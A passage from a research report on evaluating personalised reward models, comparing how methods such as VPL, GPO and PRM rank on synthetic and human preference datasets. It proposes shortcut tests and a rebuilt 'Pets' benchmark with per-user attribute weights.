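The share of contested pairs exaggerates the difference between PersonalLLM and TL;DR, because PersonalLLM's panel of eight is more likely than TL;DR's panel of five to include a dissenter. On most of PersonalLLM's contested pairs, only one or two of the eight users dissent. Assuming every user labelled every pair, two randomly chosen users disagree on 25% of pairs in TL;DR, between 26% and 40% in PersonalLLM, and between 53% and 59% in P-SOUPS (own arithmetic). The rate is much higher in P-SOUPS, as one would expect from a dataset built on opposed preferences.

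Synthetic users are perfectly consistent because a rule produces their labels. The TL;DR data contain no repeated questions, so the annotators' consistency is unknown, but Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9. They compare it to surveys, where a common rule of thumb is that a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 to 0.9 is desirable. However, alpha measures how well the items in a questionnaire agree with one another, not how often a person repeats an answer. If people repeated their answers 90% of the time and every change were a random slip, about 5% of answers would be slips, and a model that predicted everyone's true preferences perfectly would score about 95% (own arithmetic).

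Only PersonalLLM has a minority user, whose preferences match the majority's 33% of the time. The user-blind model scored 35% for this user, while a model trained only on that user's labels scored 71%. VPL also scored 35%, and its scores match the user-blind model's to two decimal places for all eight users. Posterior collapse would produce this match, but so would a copying error in the table.

The user-blind model scored 49% on P-SOUPS and 74% on PersonalLLM, which leaves 51 and 26 points of room for improvement. Dong and colleagues conclude that TL;DR offers little room for personalisation, even though the model scored only 64% on it, 26 points below a limit of 90%. A model that always sided with the majority of the five annotators would be right about 85% of the time, so personalisation could add only about five to ten points (own arithmetic). More than half of the user-blind model's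 errors on TL;DR must therefore come from misjudging what most of the annotators prefer.

### Rankings and gaps on the three datasets

The methods differ in how they use information about the user. The simplest trains a separate reward model for each user, and another adds the user's identifier to the prompt. Retrieval shows a language model three of the user's past choices on similar prompts. Group preference optimization (GPO) trains a small additional network to predict a user's choices from examples. PRM learns a vector for each user as well as what all users have in common. The table gives accuracy in percent with the largest training sets.

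| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-blind baseline | 49 | 74 | 64 |
| Separate model per user | 80 | 86 | 62 |
| User identifier in the prompt | 50 | 72 | 61 |
| Retrieval | 48 | 51 | 49 |
| VPL | 62 | 74 | 64 |
| GPO | 51 | 81 | 59 |
| PRM | 86 | 88 | 68 |

PRM beat the user-blind baseline by 37 points on P-SOUPS and 14 on PersonalLLM, which are both synthetic, and by 4 on TL;DR, which uses human preferences. PRM ranked first and retrieval last on all three datasets, but the order of the other methods changed. Separate models ranked second on both synthetic datasets but fell below the baseline on TL;DR. GPO beat the baseline by 7 points on PersonalLLM and trailed it by 5 on TL;DR.

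The result for separate models makes sense because each one ignores other annotators' labels. Those labels are useful evidence when people mostly agree, but misleading when users have opposed tastes. A dataset with too much disagreement therefore favours methods that model each user separately.

PersonalLLM does better on a test with new users, where the shortcut of matching a new user to a known one fails. Giving each new user the reward model of the most similar existing user scored between 73% and 75%, no better than the user-blind baseline. GPO reached 83% with 30 labelled pairs from the new user and 85% with 100.

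### How often people disagree, and why

TL;DR covers one narrow task and five prolific annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) studied disagreement about more typical chatbot responses, using individual annotators' labels from two human datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with labels from four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness.

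Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The rates aren't directly comparable with the 49% for TL;DR because the number of annotators and the treatment of ties differ, but they are all far below the 100% in P-SOUPS.

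Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed categories for the causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs per dataset, and three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. The table shows the share of disputed pairs with each of the main causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
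| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and that treating it as noise is a mistake. The causes they give are plausible, but they inferred them from the text without asking the annotators. The data also can't show whether an annotator who preferred the shorter answer would do so again, and a personalised reward model depends on that consistency.

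The table gives some support to synthetic datasets whose users differ on length or style. People disagree about detail and expertise, so those axes of P-SOUPS are reasonable, even though its rate of disagreement is not. UltraFeedback-P has no axis for length or format, the two most common causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts are harder to represent with a fixed set of attributes because users disagree about what the question means.

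### Scores on PRISM and Chatbot Arena

PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous language models, have many more users. But in both, only the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, so researchers can't tell which pairs people would disagree about and can't select them directly.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built the benchmark PersonalRewardBench (unrelated to Personalized RewardBench) from human-labelled pairs, using language models to estimate where people were likely to disagree. They kept users with at least five pairs and used a language model to discard questions on which reasonable people would be unlikely to disagree. They then removed pairs on which five language-model judges all agreed. This left 1,338 of 33,000 pairs from Chatbot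 Arena and 16,705 of 68,371 from PRISM.

Their method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model propose reasons for a user's past choices, keep the reasons that help predict other choices by the same user, and write a short persona from them. The persona then goes into the reward model's prompt. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiPersona*, used the same data splits to test a method that describes each user with a set of learned codes shared across the population.

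The table gives accuracy in percent with Llama models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. It also includes LoRe (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a method that represents each user as a weighted mixture of shared reward functions.

| Method | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-blind, trained by Ryan and colleagues | 69.01 | 68.31 | 61.66 | 64.29 |
| User-blind, trained by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues | 51.94 | 54.06 | 56.58 | 57.11 |
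| GPO | 53.87 | 56.69 | 55.26 | 56.48 |
| VPL | 56.69 | 54.93 | 58.26 | 58.23 |
| PAL | 60.56 | 56.69 | 56.81 | 54.23 |
| LoRe | 53.17 | 52.48 | 53.57 | 51.70 |
| EpiPersona | 59.57 | 57.45 | 60.23 | 58.54 |
| SynthesizeMe persona added to a trained reward model | 69.01 | 67.25 | 61.53 | 63.11 |

In every column, EpiPersona beats one user-blind baseline and loses to the other. The two baselines use the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the training data probably explain most of the difference between them. Ryan and colleagues trained theirs on the unfiltered data, about 23,000 Arena pairs and 43,500 PRISM pairs, including earlier choices by the test users. The benchmark's training split has only 305 Arena pairs and 6,369 PRISM pairs (own arithmetic), and a baseline limited to these would be much weaker.

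Both baselines are valid, but for different questions. A company with plenty of pooled data wants to know whether personalisation improves on the stronger model. The last row gives the fairest evidence, because SynthesizeMe's reward model had the same large training set as the stronger model. Across both datasets and three model sizes, adding personas changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 points, well within the margin of error. The stronger model may also have learned which language models' styles people tend to like, as Verhoeven and colleagues found with PRISM.

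The Arena results are too imprecise to rank the personalised methods. The test has 284 pairs, so the 95% intervals extend five or six points either side for most methods. PAL's 60.56% is higher than EpiPersona's 59.57% with the smaller model, although Zhang, Yuan and colleagues leave PAL out of their comparison. The PRISM test is about ten times larger, with intervals of less than two points either side. On that test, EpiPersona's lead over VPL is about two points with the smaller model and within the margin of error with the larger one.

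LoRe's scores show why results on synthetic users may not carry over to people. PersonalLLM's synthetic users have exactly the structure that LoRe assumes, so a test on them would favour it. On human preferences from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, LoRe scored at most 53.57%. A rival group ran that test on a small, heavily filtered dataset, so the result may understate LoRe's performance.

### The dispute over realism

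Some researchers argue that simulated users can be useful for comparing algorithms without being realistic. In *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), Balog and Zhai point out that researchers can control simulated users, so they can repeat an experiment exactly. They add that an ordinary test collection is already a simple simulation of users, so the choice is between better and worse simulations. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) states the position most directly: "simulation does not need to be perfect to be useful". On this view, waiting for a perfect simulator is pointless because building one may be as hard as building human-level AI. Dong and colleagues are sympathetic to this view and defend their two synthetic datasets as a way to show how a dataset's properties affect each algorithm.

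*AutoSim* (2026) provides some evidence for this from conversational search. A simulated searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real people, and a classifier could easily tell the two apart. The ranking of search systems was still valid because the simulator's judgements of relevance agreed with human ones. However, the unrealistic behaviour biased the evaluation until the researchers retrained the simulator to behave more like a person.

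Other researchers doubt that results on simulated users will transfer to real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through 165 tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, which raised the agents' success rates above those with real people. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses, and that the stronger language-model judges did about as well. Such weak agreement is a problem for any benchmark whose labels come from these judges, though trained human annotators also agreed only moderately with one another.

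These findings conflict less than they appear to. Inflated success rates don't change a ranking if they help every system equally. In *AutoSim*, the simulator's judgement was its realistic part, but in a preference benchmark researchers invent the judgements.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and simulated versions of them. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to talk to four language models without knowing which was which. One model was generic, one had a description of the user in its prompt, one had learned from everybody's pooled PRISM preferences, and one had also learned a vector for each participant. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each person.

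The simulated participants reproduced the broad ranking of the four models, but they predicted a particular person's choices much less accurately than that person's own consistency would allow. They were also more alike than real people and more influenced by a response's position on the screen. Among the human participants, the model with individual vectors did only marginally better than the one trained on pooled preferences.

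A personalisation benchmark consists of individual choices, which are exactly what the simulation got wrong. The benchmark can still be useful without predicting any real person's choices, provided its simulated users' tastes are about as hard to infer as real people's, so that methods that work on them also work on people. Whether that condition holds is an empirical question, and realistic-looking personas cannot settle it.

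### Ranking the same methods twice

We can check the claim by running the same methods on synthetic and human data and comparing the two rankings of the methods. Results from Dong and colleagues allow a small version of this test. The table gives Spearman correlations between the rankings, calculated for this report, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Rankings compared | All seven methods | Without PRM and retrieval |
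|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| P-SOUPS and TL;DR | 0.63 | −0.05 |
| PersonalLLM and TL;DR | 0.60 | −0.16 |

The two synthetic datasets agree with each other better than either agrees with the human dataset, TL;DR. Their agreement with TL;DR comes entirely from the methods at the top and bottom. This suggests that a synthetic benchmark can identify a very good or very bad method but may put the rest in the wrong order. The evidence is weak because the five middle scores on TL;DR span only five points, so small errors could reorder them. Also, with seven methods, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and neither correlation with TL;DR does.

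A convincing study would include more methods (with 15, a correlation of about 0.52 would be significant) and give them all the same language model and amount of training data. It would also need a human dataset in which many users each label enough pairs to reveal their tastes, several people judge each pair, and some questions are asked twice. In TL;DR, several people judge the same pairs, but this comparison includes only five people. PRISM has well over a thousand people, with one judge per pair. If the methods ranked in the same order on synthetic data and on such a human dataset, synthetic benchmarks would be a sound way to choose between algorithms, even if they exaggerated the gains as much as P-SOUPS appears to.

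## Testing and repairing a benchmark

Collecting enough human preferences to check a synthetic benchmark is expensive. Before anyone does so, the designer can run inexpensive tests of whether a model could score highly through a shortcut. Some of these tests would be impossible with human data because they require knowing the labelling rule and being able to generate any label.

| Test | What to do | Result that signals a shortcut | What to change |
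|---|---|---|---|
| User-blind baseline | Train a reward model without context examples | It scores nearly as well as the personalised model | Balance the labels on each pair |
| Item table | Replace each response with the name of its item, and fit one reward per item | The table matches the reward model | Hold out items, or make preferences depend on the prompt |
| Response-only classifier | Hide the prompt and the user | It beats 50% on balanced pairs | Rewrite the responses, or let users with opposite tastes label the same pair |
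| Another user's context | Keep the context pairs but use another user's labels | Accuracy hardly falls, although the two users often disagree | Remove whatever else predicts the labels |
| Shuffled context labels | Replace the labels with coin tosses | Accuracy stays above the user-blind level | Assign context pairs to users at random |
| Pair numbers without text | Replace each context pair with a number | Accuracy hardly falls | Use different context pairs in training and testing |
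| Unseen items, users and combinations of axes | Score familiar and unfamiliar cases separately | Accuracy is high only on familiar cases | Add variety, and keep the unfamiliar cases in the main test |
| Number of context examples | Test with none, one, two, four, eight and more | Accuracy stops rising after one example | Add axes of disagreement and users with mixed tastes |
| Contested and agreed pairs | Score them separately | A high average hides chance-level accuracy on contested pairs | Add contested pairs and report both scores |

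The user-blind baseline, the item table and the response-only classifier don't need a personalised model, so they are a sensible place to start.

### Baselines with missing information

Before training a model, a designer can calculate the highest score possible without user information by counting how many labels on each pair favour the more popular response. If a baseline trained without that information scores well below this figure, it probably isn't processing the text well. A score clearly above it suggests a leak, such as a user identifier left in the prompt.

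A score below 50% also needs an explanation. EValueSteer's pairs are balanced, yet Ghate and colleagues found that the model that did best with a full user profile scored only 42% without one. The models they tested favoured secular values and verbose, confident language, so perhaps the correct answers more often had the opposite traits. If so, a model could raise its score by learning to reverse its usual preferences, without learning anything about the user.

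The baseline for a personalised model should be trained separately without context, because a model trained with context may work badly when that context is blanked out. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tested a model that sorts news articles into 15 categories using six other articles from the same user. Those articles raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points over the same model with its history blanked out, but by only 2.3 points over a model trained without any history.

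Recommender-system researchers use a control much like the item table. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) compares a personalised scorer with a single ranking of products by estimated average score, used for every user. The personalised scorer placed the right product in a user's top ten 6.95% of the time for beauty products and 3.81% for sports goods, against 1.30% and 1.93% for the single ranking. On sports goods, the single ranking therefore achieved about half the personalised scorer's result without using any information about the user (own arithmetic). In a preference dataset without a closed list of items, the table can use anything else that recurs, such as the language model that wrote each response.

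*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a good procedure for the response-only classifier, though it was developed for questions about images and videos. The designer splits the test set into five parts, trains a model on four of them with the images withheld, and scores it on the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, a language model that saw no video scored 24.7 out of 100 before this training and 42.7 after it. Some of the patterns were very simple. For example, over half of the answers to counting questions were "2". The procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for 5,130 questions.

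The score before training is also useful because it separates a model's prior knowledge and biases from what it learns from the benchmark. On MMMU, which requires a lot of factual knowledge, training added almost nothing to the score, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. In a preference benchmark, a classifier might favour long answers from the start but would have to learn from the data that the winning response often begins with "Since you". Here too, all labels for a pair belong in the same part of the split, as do all pairs that share a response.

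The procedure also gives each question a score, so a designer can delete the most predictable ones. Brown and colleagues tried this on VSI-Bench with hand-written filters that removed 54% of the questions. For a model trained on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random did not change the gap. However, the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the pruned benchmark tests a different mixture of skills. Synthetic responses are easy to replace, so rewriting the predictable pairs is usually better than deleting them.

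*RMGAP* (2026) uses another remedy. Each item has four responses in different styles, and a language model writes a separate prompt for each, so that every response is the right answer to one prompt. A classifier that sees only the responses therefore cannot tell which one is correct. Two paraphrases of each prompt show whether a reward model's choice depends on the exact wording.

### Changing the context

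If a model uses a user's tastes, it should perform worse when given someone else's context. Researchers often swap in the context of a random user, whose history may differ in topic as well as taste. Romanova and colleagues compared several replacements in their news experiment.

| Articles given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and similar in content | 78.4% |
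| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, with a model trained that way | 77.1% |

Replacing a user's articles with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 points, but replacing them with closely matched articles lowered it by only 0.9. The larger drop is therefore weaker evidence of personalisation than it seems. Most of it came from misleading the model, since a random user's articles gave worse results than no articles at all. When the researchers replaced the articles with their category labels, the gap between the user's own history and a random user's was still 86% as large.

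With invented users, the designer can make a cleaner swap by keeping the context pairs and changing only the labels to those another user would have given, so the topics stay the same. If the model infers tastes perfectly, its accuracy should equal the share of test pairs on which the two users agree. The designer can also try other users with progressively more similar tastes and check that accuracy rises accordingly. With two opposed groups, half of all random swaps would pick someone from the same group and change nothing, so the designer should choose the other user deliberately.

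Replacing users' labels with coin tosses removes their preferences but leaves the text. If a model still beats the user-blind baseline, it must be recognising users by which pairs they labelled. This can happen when users choose their own topics, or when the designer removes each user's tied pairs. VPL passed this test when Poddar and colleagues flipped half of the labels in its context. With a quarter flipped, it still beat the user-blind methods, and longer contexts made it more accurate.

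A fixed survey allows a different shortcut, in which the model memorises what each answer means. To test for this, the designer trains a second encoder that receives only each survey pair's ID number and the user's choice. If this encoder does as well as the original, a good score doesn't show that the model interprets the context. On new survey pairs, the second encoder should do worse than the original because it wasn't trained on their ID numbers.

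A model can even use context merely to identify the user. Romanova and colleagues trained a model that received another person's articles in place of the user's own, with each user always paired with the same other person. It scored 78.9%, almost as high as with the user's own articles. This may be entirely because the substituted articles were on similar subjects. But since the pairing never changed, the model could also have used the articles to recognise the user. Only a test on new users can rule out such recognition.

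### The label-swap test

The label-swap test reverses every choice in a user's context examples, as SPL does during training. Kim and Kim first tried this with VPL on Pets, using two Llama models. Throughout training, they gave the encoder the original and the swapped examples and measured how much the resulting mean (μ) and log-variance differed between the two.

With Llama-3.2-3B, the two mean vectors were similar at first, then moved apart and settled into near mirror images:

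$$\mu_{\text{swap}} \approx -\mu$$

The log-variances stayed about the same, which makes sense because a swap reverses the direction of the evidence but not the amount. With Llama-3.1-8B, the differences in both the means and the log-variances shrank to zero, a sign of posterior collapse.

Measuring accuracy after the swap is also useful, because a vector can change without affecting the predictions. On contested pairs with two opposed groups, the accuracy of a model that relies entirely on the user's choices should change from a to 1 − a. For the smaller Llama model, that would mean a fall from 99.67% to 0.33%. If the larger model ignored the choices, its accuracy would stay at 75.33% (own arithmetic).

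A model can pass the label-swap test on Pets by learning only to tell two groups apart, even if it can't work out an unfamiliar person's tastes. The context examples contain only dog-cat pairs, so a dog person's context might be three sentences about dogs, each preferred to a sentence about cats. After the swap, the cat sentence is preferred in all three pairs, and the context looks exactly like a cat person's. The encoder saw many such users in training.

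With context examples from all six animal pairs, the swap would create a new kind of user. A reversed dog person ranks rabbits first, then cats, dogs and birds, and no user in Pets has that order. The model should then predict that this user prefers rabbits to birds, which it could never do if it had only stored the two existing rankings. The test is demanding because every training label put birds above rabbits. A model that failed it would be unable to generalise beyond the users it was trained on, but might still predict those users' preferences well.

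### Splitting the score

Scoring contested and agreed pairs separately requires knowing how different users would label the same pair, but PERSONA and Personalized RewardBench have only one user per pair. *Omni-Reward* (2025) suggests using the model's default preference as a substitute for a second user. Its benchmark gives a written criterion for the better response. *Omni-Reward* first recorded which response each model preferred without the criterion, then compared accuracy on pairs where the criterion agreed with that preference and pairs where the criterion reversed it. On the reversed pairs, accuracy was lower by an average of 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

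A designer can do the same with user profiles, but the gap can make a model's personalisation look worse than it is. Some of the model's default choices are wrong because it misread the responses, and it may misread them again when given the user's profile. Those errors all fall in the reversed group.

Users seen in training and new users also need separate scores. In the news experiment, Romanova and colleagues trained models on half of the users and tested them on both halves. Using a user's own articles instead of a similar user's raised the score by 3.2 points for users in the training half, but by only 0.65 points for new users, which was indistinguishable from zero. Averaging the two results would have suggested a modest benefit for everybody.

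Designers should plot accuracy against the number of context examples, starting at zero, where a personalised model can do no better than a user-blind one. Because they know the labelling rule, they can also calculate how an ideal model would improve with each example. If the ideal model stops improving after one example, the benchmark cannot show that any model does more than recognise a user's group.

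### Rebuilding Pets

The original Pets has four animals and two stored rankings. This larger version has twelve animals with scores from one to five for size, noise, affection and lifespan. Every user has an individual weight for each attribute. The reward for animal a is the weighted sum of its scores,

$$R_u(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k^{(u)}\, s_k(a)$$

and the user prefers the animal with the higher reward. Each weight comes from the same bell curve centred on zero, so liking an attribute is as common as disliking it, and a user-blind model scores 50% on every pair.

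Ada and Ben are two example users. Ada's weights are −0.8 for size, −1.5 for noise, 2.0 for affection and 0.5 for lifespan, so she mainly wants a quiet, affectionate pet. Ben's weights, in the same order, are 1.5, 0.4, −1.0 and 0.7, so he likes large, long-lived animals that don't want much cuddling. The attribute scores are invented, and the last four animals never appear in training (own arithmetic).

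| Animal | Size | Noise | Affection | Lifespan | Ada's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Cat | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Rabbit | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Parrot | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Goldfish | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Tortoise | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Hamster | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Pony | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
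| Goat (held out) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −2.5 | 8.2 |
| Ferret (held out) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Snake (held out) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| Frog (held out) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −3.3 | 4.2 |

For example, Ada's reward for a ferret is −0.8 × 2 − 1.5 × 2 + 2.0 × 4 + 0.5 × 2, or 4.4.

Twelve animals, eight for training and four held out, form 66 pairs. Of these, 28 contain two training animals, 32 contain one training animal and one held-out animal, and six contain two held-out animals. A language model writes many short descriptions of each animal, all similar in length, varied in wording and covering all four attributes. Some of the descriptions are only for testing. The context examples are chosen at random from the 28 training pairs, and the test users have new weights.

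Ada and Ben disagree on 13 of the 28 training pairs. These are their choices on the six wholly new ones:

| Pair | Ada prefers | Ben prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Goat and ferret | Ferret | Goat |
| Goat and snake | Snake | Goat |
| Goat and frog | Goat | Goat |
| Ferret and snake | Ferret | Snake |
| Ferret and frog | Ferret | Frog |
| Snake and frog | Snake | Snake |

An item table would store, for each user, one number per training animal, eight in all. It could reproduce all 28 training labels for Ada and Ben, but no training label involves a ferret or a goat. Any numbers for those two animals would fit the labels equally well, so the table has no basis for choosing between them and scores 50% on the wholly new pairs. Matching Ada to a training user with an identical ranking wouldn't help, because that user never labelled a ferret either.

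The mixed pairs are less reliable as a test. Suppose the designer held out four animals at random and the model has stored a user's full ranking of the other eight. It can choose the familiar animal if that animal is in the top four of that ranking, and the new animal otherwise. This policy is right 72.2% of the time, although the model has no information about the new animal. Averaged over all 66 pairs, the same model would score 82.0% (own arithmetic). A paper that reported only this average could easily present a stored ranking as a success.

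A model that understands the attributes has something to work with. A pony is larger, less affectionate and longer-lived than a cat, and a goat differs from a ferret in the same ways, as well as being louder. If d₁ and d₂ are the lists of score differences within two pairs, the probability that a random user makes the corresponding choice on both is

$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{d_1 \cdot d_2}{\lVert d_1\rVert\,\lVert d_2\rVert}\right)$$

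A context example comparing a pony with a cat predicts the choice between a goat and a ferret with 82% accuracy. Ada prefers the cat and the ferret, and Ben prefers the pony and the goat, so the prediction is right for both. The same context example predicts the choice between a snake and a frog with only 68% accuracy, and the prediction is wrong for Ada (own arithmetic). More examples would correct this by showing how much she dislikes noise.

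The rebuilt dataset also allows a better label-swap test, in which the designer reverses one weight and recalculates the context labels instead of reversing everything. If Ada liked noise as much as she now dislikes it, she would prefer both the goat and the frog to the snake, but her other four choices among the held-out animals would stay the same (own arithmetic). A model that has only learned to reverse all of a user's preferences would change all six.

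### What the harder version costs

The labels become more fragile. Ben prefers goats to ponies by only 0.1, so he would pick the pony 48% of the time if his choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula. The attribute scores are also a matter of judgement. Ada prefers cats to rabbits by 0.2, but rating rabbits one point higher for affection would reverse that label (own arithmetic). Removing close pairs would reduce this noise but also remove the comparisons that reveal a user's weights most precisely.

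Each user has to label more pairs. Four weights can produce up to 3,976 rankings of the eight training animals, and if all were equally common, telling them apart would take at least 12 comparisons (own calculation), or considerably more if the pairs were chosen at random. Each user might therefore need 20 or more context examples, compared with one to four in the original.

Failure is also harder to explain, because a low score could mean that the model misread the descriptions, inferred the wrong weights, or couldn't apply the right ones to a new animal. Two extra runs help narrow down the cause. In one, the model receives the attribute scores as numbers instead of text, so it can't misread the descriptions. In the other, it receives the user's true weights, so it doesn't have to infer them.

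Six pairs are a very small test, and the result depends heavily on which four animals the designer holds out. Dividing the twelve animals into three sets of four and holding out each set in turn would give 18 wholly new pairs, but would require three training runs (own arithmetic).

Some shortcuts still work when every test item is new. A designer might decide that most people like affectionate pets, and centre the affection weight one standard deviation above zero. A user-blind model that learned this common preference would score an average of 67% on the six wholly new pairs (own arithmetic). It would generalise properly to unseen animals without personalising at all. Such common weights may be realistic, but they make the user-blind baseline necessary even with new items.

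The weighted sum also favours methods that share its structure. Barreto and colleagues' approach learns shared features and fits a weight to each feature for each user, which exactly matches this labelling rule. Adding a second rule that is not a weighted sum, such as one where noise matters only if the animal is large, would show how much a method's lead depends on that match.

### What the documentation should report

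Ghate and colleagues set a good example by listing the components of EValueSteer, so a reader can check the total number of pairs and see how few separate conversations it contains. They also report that their human reviewers agreed with each other 95.5% of the time. For a personalisation benchmark, the documentation should include:

- the number of users, the number of distinct labelling rules, and how the users' preferences are distributed and correlated;
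- the full labelling rule, with its treatment of ties, noise and conflicts between preferences;
- the number of pairs before and after each filter, the share of contested pairs, and how often two random users disagree;
- the source of the responses, with the exact instructions for any language model that wrote them;
- the number of context examples, the size of the pool they come from, and any selection of informative pairs;
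- what the test set holds out, with separate results for familiar and unfamiliar items, users and combinations of preferences;
- the best possible user-blind score, the score of a model that knows each user's rule, and the results of the shortcut tests;
- the number of test pairs and training runs, and the variation between runs.

Scoring rules belong in the documentation too. In the news experiment, Romanova and colleagues found that careless processing of the model's output lowered one method's accuracy by 4.5 points but did not affect the accuracy of a competing method. Repeating a training run with the same random seed also changed accuracy from 74.45% to 73.46%, a drop as large as some published differences between methods.

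The released files should include the labels, the user identifiers and the exact commands that generated the dataset. If someone later changes a filter or the pool of context pairs, the new version needs its own name to avoid confusion like that now surrounding UF-P-2.
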